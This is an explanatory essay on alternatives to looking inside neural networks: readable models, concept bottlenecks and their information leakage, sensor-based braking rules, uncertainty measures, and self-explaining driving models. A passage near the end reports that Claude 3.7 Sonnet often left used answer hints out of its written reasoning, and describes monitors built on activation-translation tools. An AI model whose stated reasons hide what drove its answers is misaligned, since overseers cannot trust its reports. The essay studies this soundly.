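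A picture of the network would not necessarily have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo had driven into floodwater in Texas that April. By the recall report's account, the system detected the water, so a heatmap of the camera network could have highlighted it correctly, and the fault could still have been in what the car did next.

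The November recall over police hand signals followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Ordinary logs of what the car detected, and when, could show a sequence like that. The cause of the school-bus failures is harder to judge from outside. The cars first slowed or stopped, so they had probably detected the bus, but it is unclear why they moved again.

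### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build readable models instead. If a simple explanation agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones. An explanation that agreed on every case could replace the black box. Rudin also showed two nearly identical heatmaps of a photograph of a husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

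She doubted that readable models must be less accurate. If many different models fit the data about equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues' fifty networks did, there is a fair chance that one of them is readable. This argument is most convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a readable model for images must first turn pixels into something people can name.

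HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and their co-authors draw a similar distinction between a readable model, which makes the decision itself, and an explanation, which is a second function that approximates an opaque model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers that even an approximation can improve doctors' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of doctor and software together. The trials with clinicians support this only weakly, since adding an explanation usually produced little or no gain.

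*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends readable models against the charge that favouring them is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, which gives developers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors alone are right about 75% of patients. If an opaque network is right about 90% but doctors follow it for only half of their patients, they will be right about 82.5% overall. A readable network that is right about 85% would do better if doctors always followed it. A trial would have to show whether doctors really behave this way.

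### Making the decision pass through named concepts

The best-known readable design for images is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020. Like CW-Net's planner, it calculates the score for each answer only from the scores of named concepts. For a bird photograph, the score for "barn swallow" might be 2 × blue wings + 1 × forked tail − 3 × yellow legs. If the network gives all three concepts a score of 1, the total is 0. Unlike a heatmap, this design lets a person correct the network's mistakes. A birdwatcher who sees that the "yellow legs" are really a twig can set that concept to 0, which raises the total to 3.

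The catch is information leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information beyond what their names suggest. Take an embedding with two activations, x₁ and x₂, and two meaningless concepts called "spicy" and "loud":

- spicy = x₁ + x₂
- loud = x₁ − x₂

The last layer can recover the whole embedding from x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because half their sum is x₁ and half their difference is x₂. The model can then be as accurate as the original network while its explanations are irrelevant to the image, such as attributing its recognition of a swallow to the photograph being "spicy".

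In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that looked for each concept only in pictures of the species it was supposed to describe. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model still came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two "concepts" per prediction, because learning a word that appears only with one species is almost the same as learning the species.

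### Concepts that the network has already learned

De Santis and colleagues, from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, suspected that part of the trouble was the choice of concepts. Lists written in advance by people or language models can include things that the network can't see. For skin lesions, one such list included "warm to the touch". Their own method takes the concepts from a trained network:

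1. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's embeddings into features, and the researchers discard those that are almost never active.
2. A language model that accepts images, GPT-4.1, looks at ten pictures that activate a feature and ten that don't, and names the difference.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures.
4. The researchers train a new concept layer on these marks, then a last layer that predicts the answer from the concepts.

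They train the concept layer on the marks instead of using the autoencoder's features directly, because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature does. The training helps the layer match what the name means.

To limit leakage, they also restrict how many concepts matter. For each picture and each possible answer, they count the fewest concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two make up 90% and the first three 96%, so the count is three. With an average count of five, the accuracies were:

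| Pictures | Original network | New method | Best of the earlier methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method clearly beats its rivals but still loses accuracy. On the skin lesions, a loss of 6.6 points means about 100 extra mistakes in a test of some 1,500 pictures, the kind of loss London had in mind. De Santis says in MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* that black boxes still outperform the method. These results do not support Rudin's hope that a readable model need not be less accurate, although another readable design might do better. Losing some of that accuracy might also be an improvement, because models can score well on ordinary test sets by using shortcuts.

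Allowing more concepts narrows the gap but increases the leakage again. On the birds, once the average number of concepts reached ten, models trained on real concepts did little better than those trained on random words. Even under the strictest limit, models trained on random words did far better than chance, so the limit reduces leakage but doesn't remove it.

In one of the skin examples, the model mistook a lesion for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that score to zero, the model's answer became correct. A dermatologist could follow this explanation and dispute it. But it doesn't show how the model got from pixels to "nests", and a pen mark could in principle have caused the high score.

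*Concepts from Representations (2026)* describes a similar method that takes its concepts from CLIP. Both methods start with a sparse autoencoder, so they still require looking inside the network and are alternatives to heatmaps more than to interpretability.

### Extra sensors, fixed rules and measures of doubt

A laser scanner measures distance by timing a pulse of light. If the pulse returns after 200 nanoseconds, the object is 30 metres away, whatever it is. A car approaching the object at 15 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 8), or about 14 metres, to stop. A rule can brake the car once the distance falls to 14 metres plus a margin. The rule doesn't use the network's label for the object, so it would still work if the label kept changing, as it did in Tempe.

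According to Waymo's safety page, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. These make up about a quarter of all crashes, so the braking would prevent roughly one crash in eight. The system provides this large benefit without offering any insight.

A backup helps most when it fails at different times from the main system. If the cameras miss one obstacle in 1,000 and the laser independently misses one in 100, they will both miss only one in 100,000. But if dense fog causes all the cameras' misses and also stops the laser from detecting obstacles, they will both miss one in 1,000, and the backup adds nothing. Many emergency braking systems also use neural networks to recognise pedestrians, so they can share the main system's weaknesses.

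Braking rules don't help when nothing solid is in the way, as can happen in a closed freeway lane or beside a stopped school bus. A good backup can also hide a fault, as the emergency system did with the cyclist in the CW-Net test.

Measures of uncertainty let a system pass doubtful cases to a person. One of them, conformal prediction, comes with a guarantee. Suppose a hospital takes 99 X-rays with known diagnoses and records 1 − p for each, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. It takes the 90th smallest of these numbers, say 0.7. For each new patient, the software then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. If new patients resemble the first 99, the list includes the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, on average. If the list includes both pneumonia and heart failure, the doctor knows to look again.

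Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning, since D'Amour and colleagues' networks disagreed more often on unusual photographs. But if every network has learned to rely on hospital A's metal marker, they will all confidently give the same answer, and there will be no warning. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds when the software moves to a hospital without markers.

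### Can a car simply say why it braked?

Some driving models now explain their driving in words. In 2024, the British company Wayve presented LINGO-2, which comments on its own driving. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, writes a short explanation before it outputs a path. A sentence such as "slowing because the officer has raised a hand" names the cue and connects it to the action, which a bright patch on a heatmap cannot do. The sentence also takes only about 50 bytes to store, far less than activations would.

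A driving model's written explanation may not give the real cause of its actions. A model trained on people's commentary learns what a person would say about a scene, while the part that steers may respond to something else. This can happen even when the model writes the explanation first, if the steering part also has direct access to the images. NVIDIA's developers trained their model to make its reasons and its path agree, but the two can agree without the reasons causing the path. For example, a model could output "slowing for the cyclist" and slow down every time, even though a shadow caused both.

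Evidence from language models suggests that written explanations often leave out what influenced an answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. More recently, Anthropic has described an internal workspace in Claude that holds information that does not appear in the model's output.

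Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into readable text, which Anthropic has trained Claude to do with its own activations. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translation into text was proving tractable. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

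This work concerns language models, whose activations are already used to produce words. It may not carry over easily to a network that steers, since even the written descriptions of vision features in Gu and colleagues' study did only modestly better than guessing on birds and cars.

An engineer can test a stated reason without any translation. If a car's explanation is that it slowed for a cyclist, the engineer can erase the cyclist from the recording and run the model again. If the car still slows, the cyclist was not necessary, though another cue may have been enough by itself. The engineer can also keep the images and change the words of the explanation. If the car's path stays the same, the words were probably not part of the decision.

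### Which jobs need a view inside?

The alternatives do quite different jobs, and each leaves something open:

| Job | What can do it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare injuries with human driving | A long crash record | Deaths, new software, dangerous acts that cause no crash |
| Avoid hitting a solid object | A laser scanner or radar with a braking rule | Faults that the brakes hide |
| Pass doubtful cases to a person | A measure of uncertainty | Confident mistakes |
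| Trace a wrong answer to a wrong concept | A concept layer | Why the network detected the concept |
| Check a stated reason | Edited recordings | Causes that nobody thinks to edit |

None of these methods can reliably find a shortcut that nobody suspects and that works at every test site, such as relying on a chest tube in an X-ray. Accuracy stays high, several networks may agree, and a written explanation may mention only the lung. A concept layer might list "tube" among its reasons, but only if it draws on what the network has learned, and checking that requires looking inside the network.

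Engineers face a similar problem when they repair a self-driving car that uses an end-to-end network. If the car drives past a school bus and has logged neither detected objects nor reliable reasons, they can edit the recording to learn which cues matter. But they would have to examine the network's activations to tell whether it failed to detect the bus's flashing lights or detected them but didn't stop the car.
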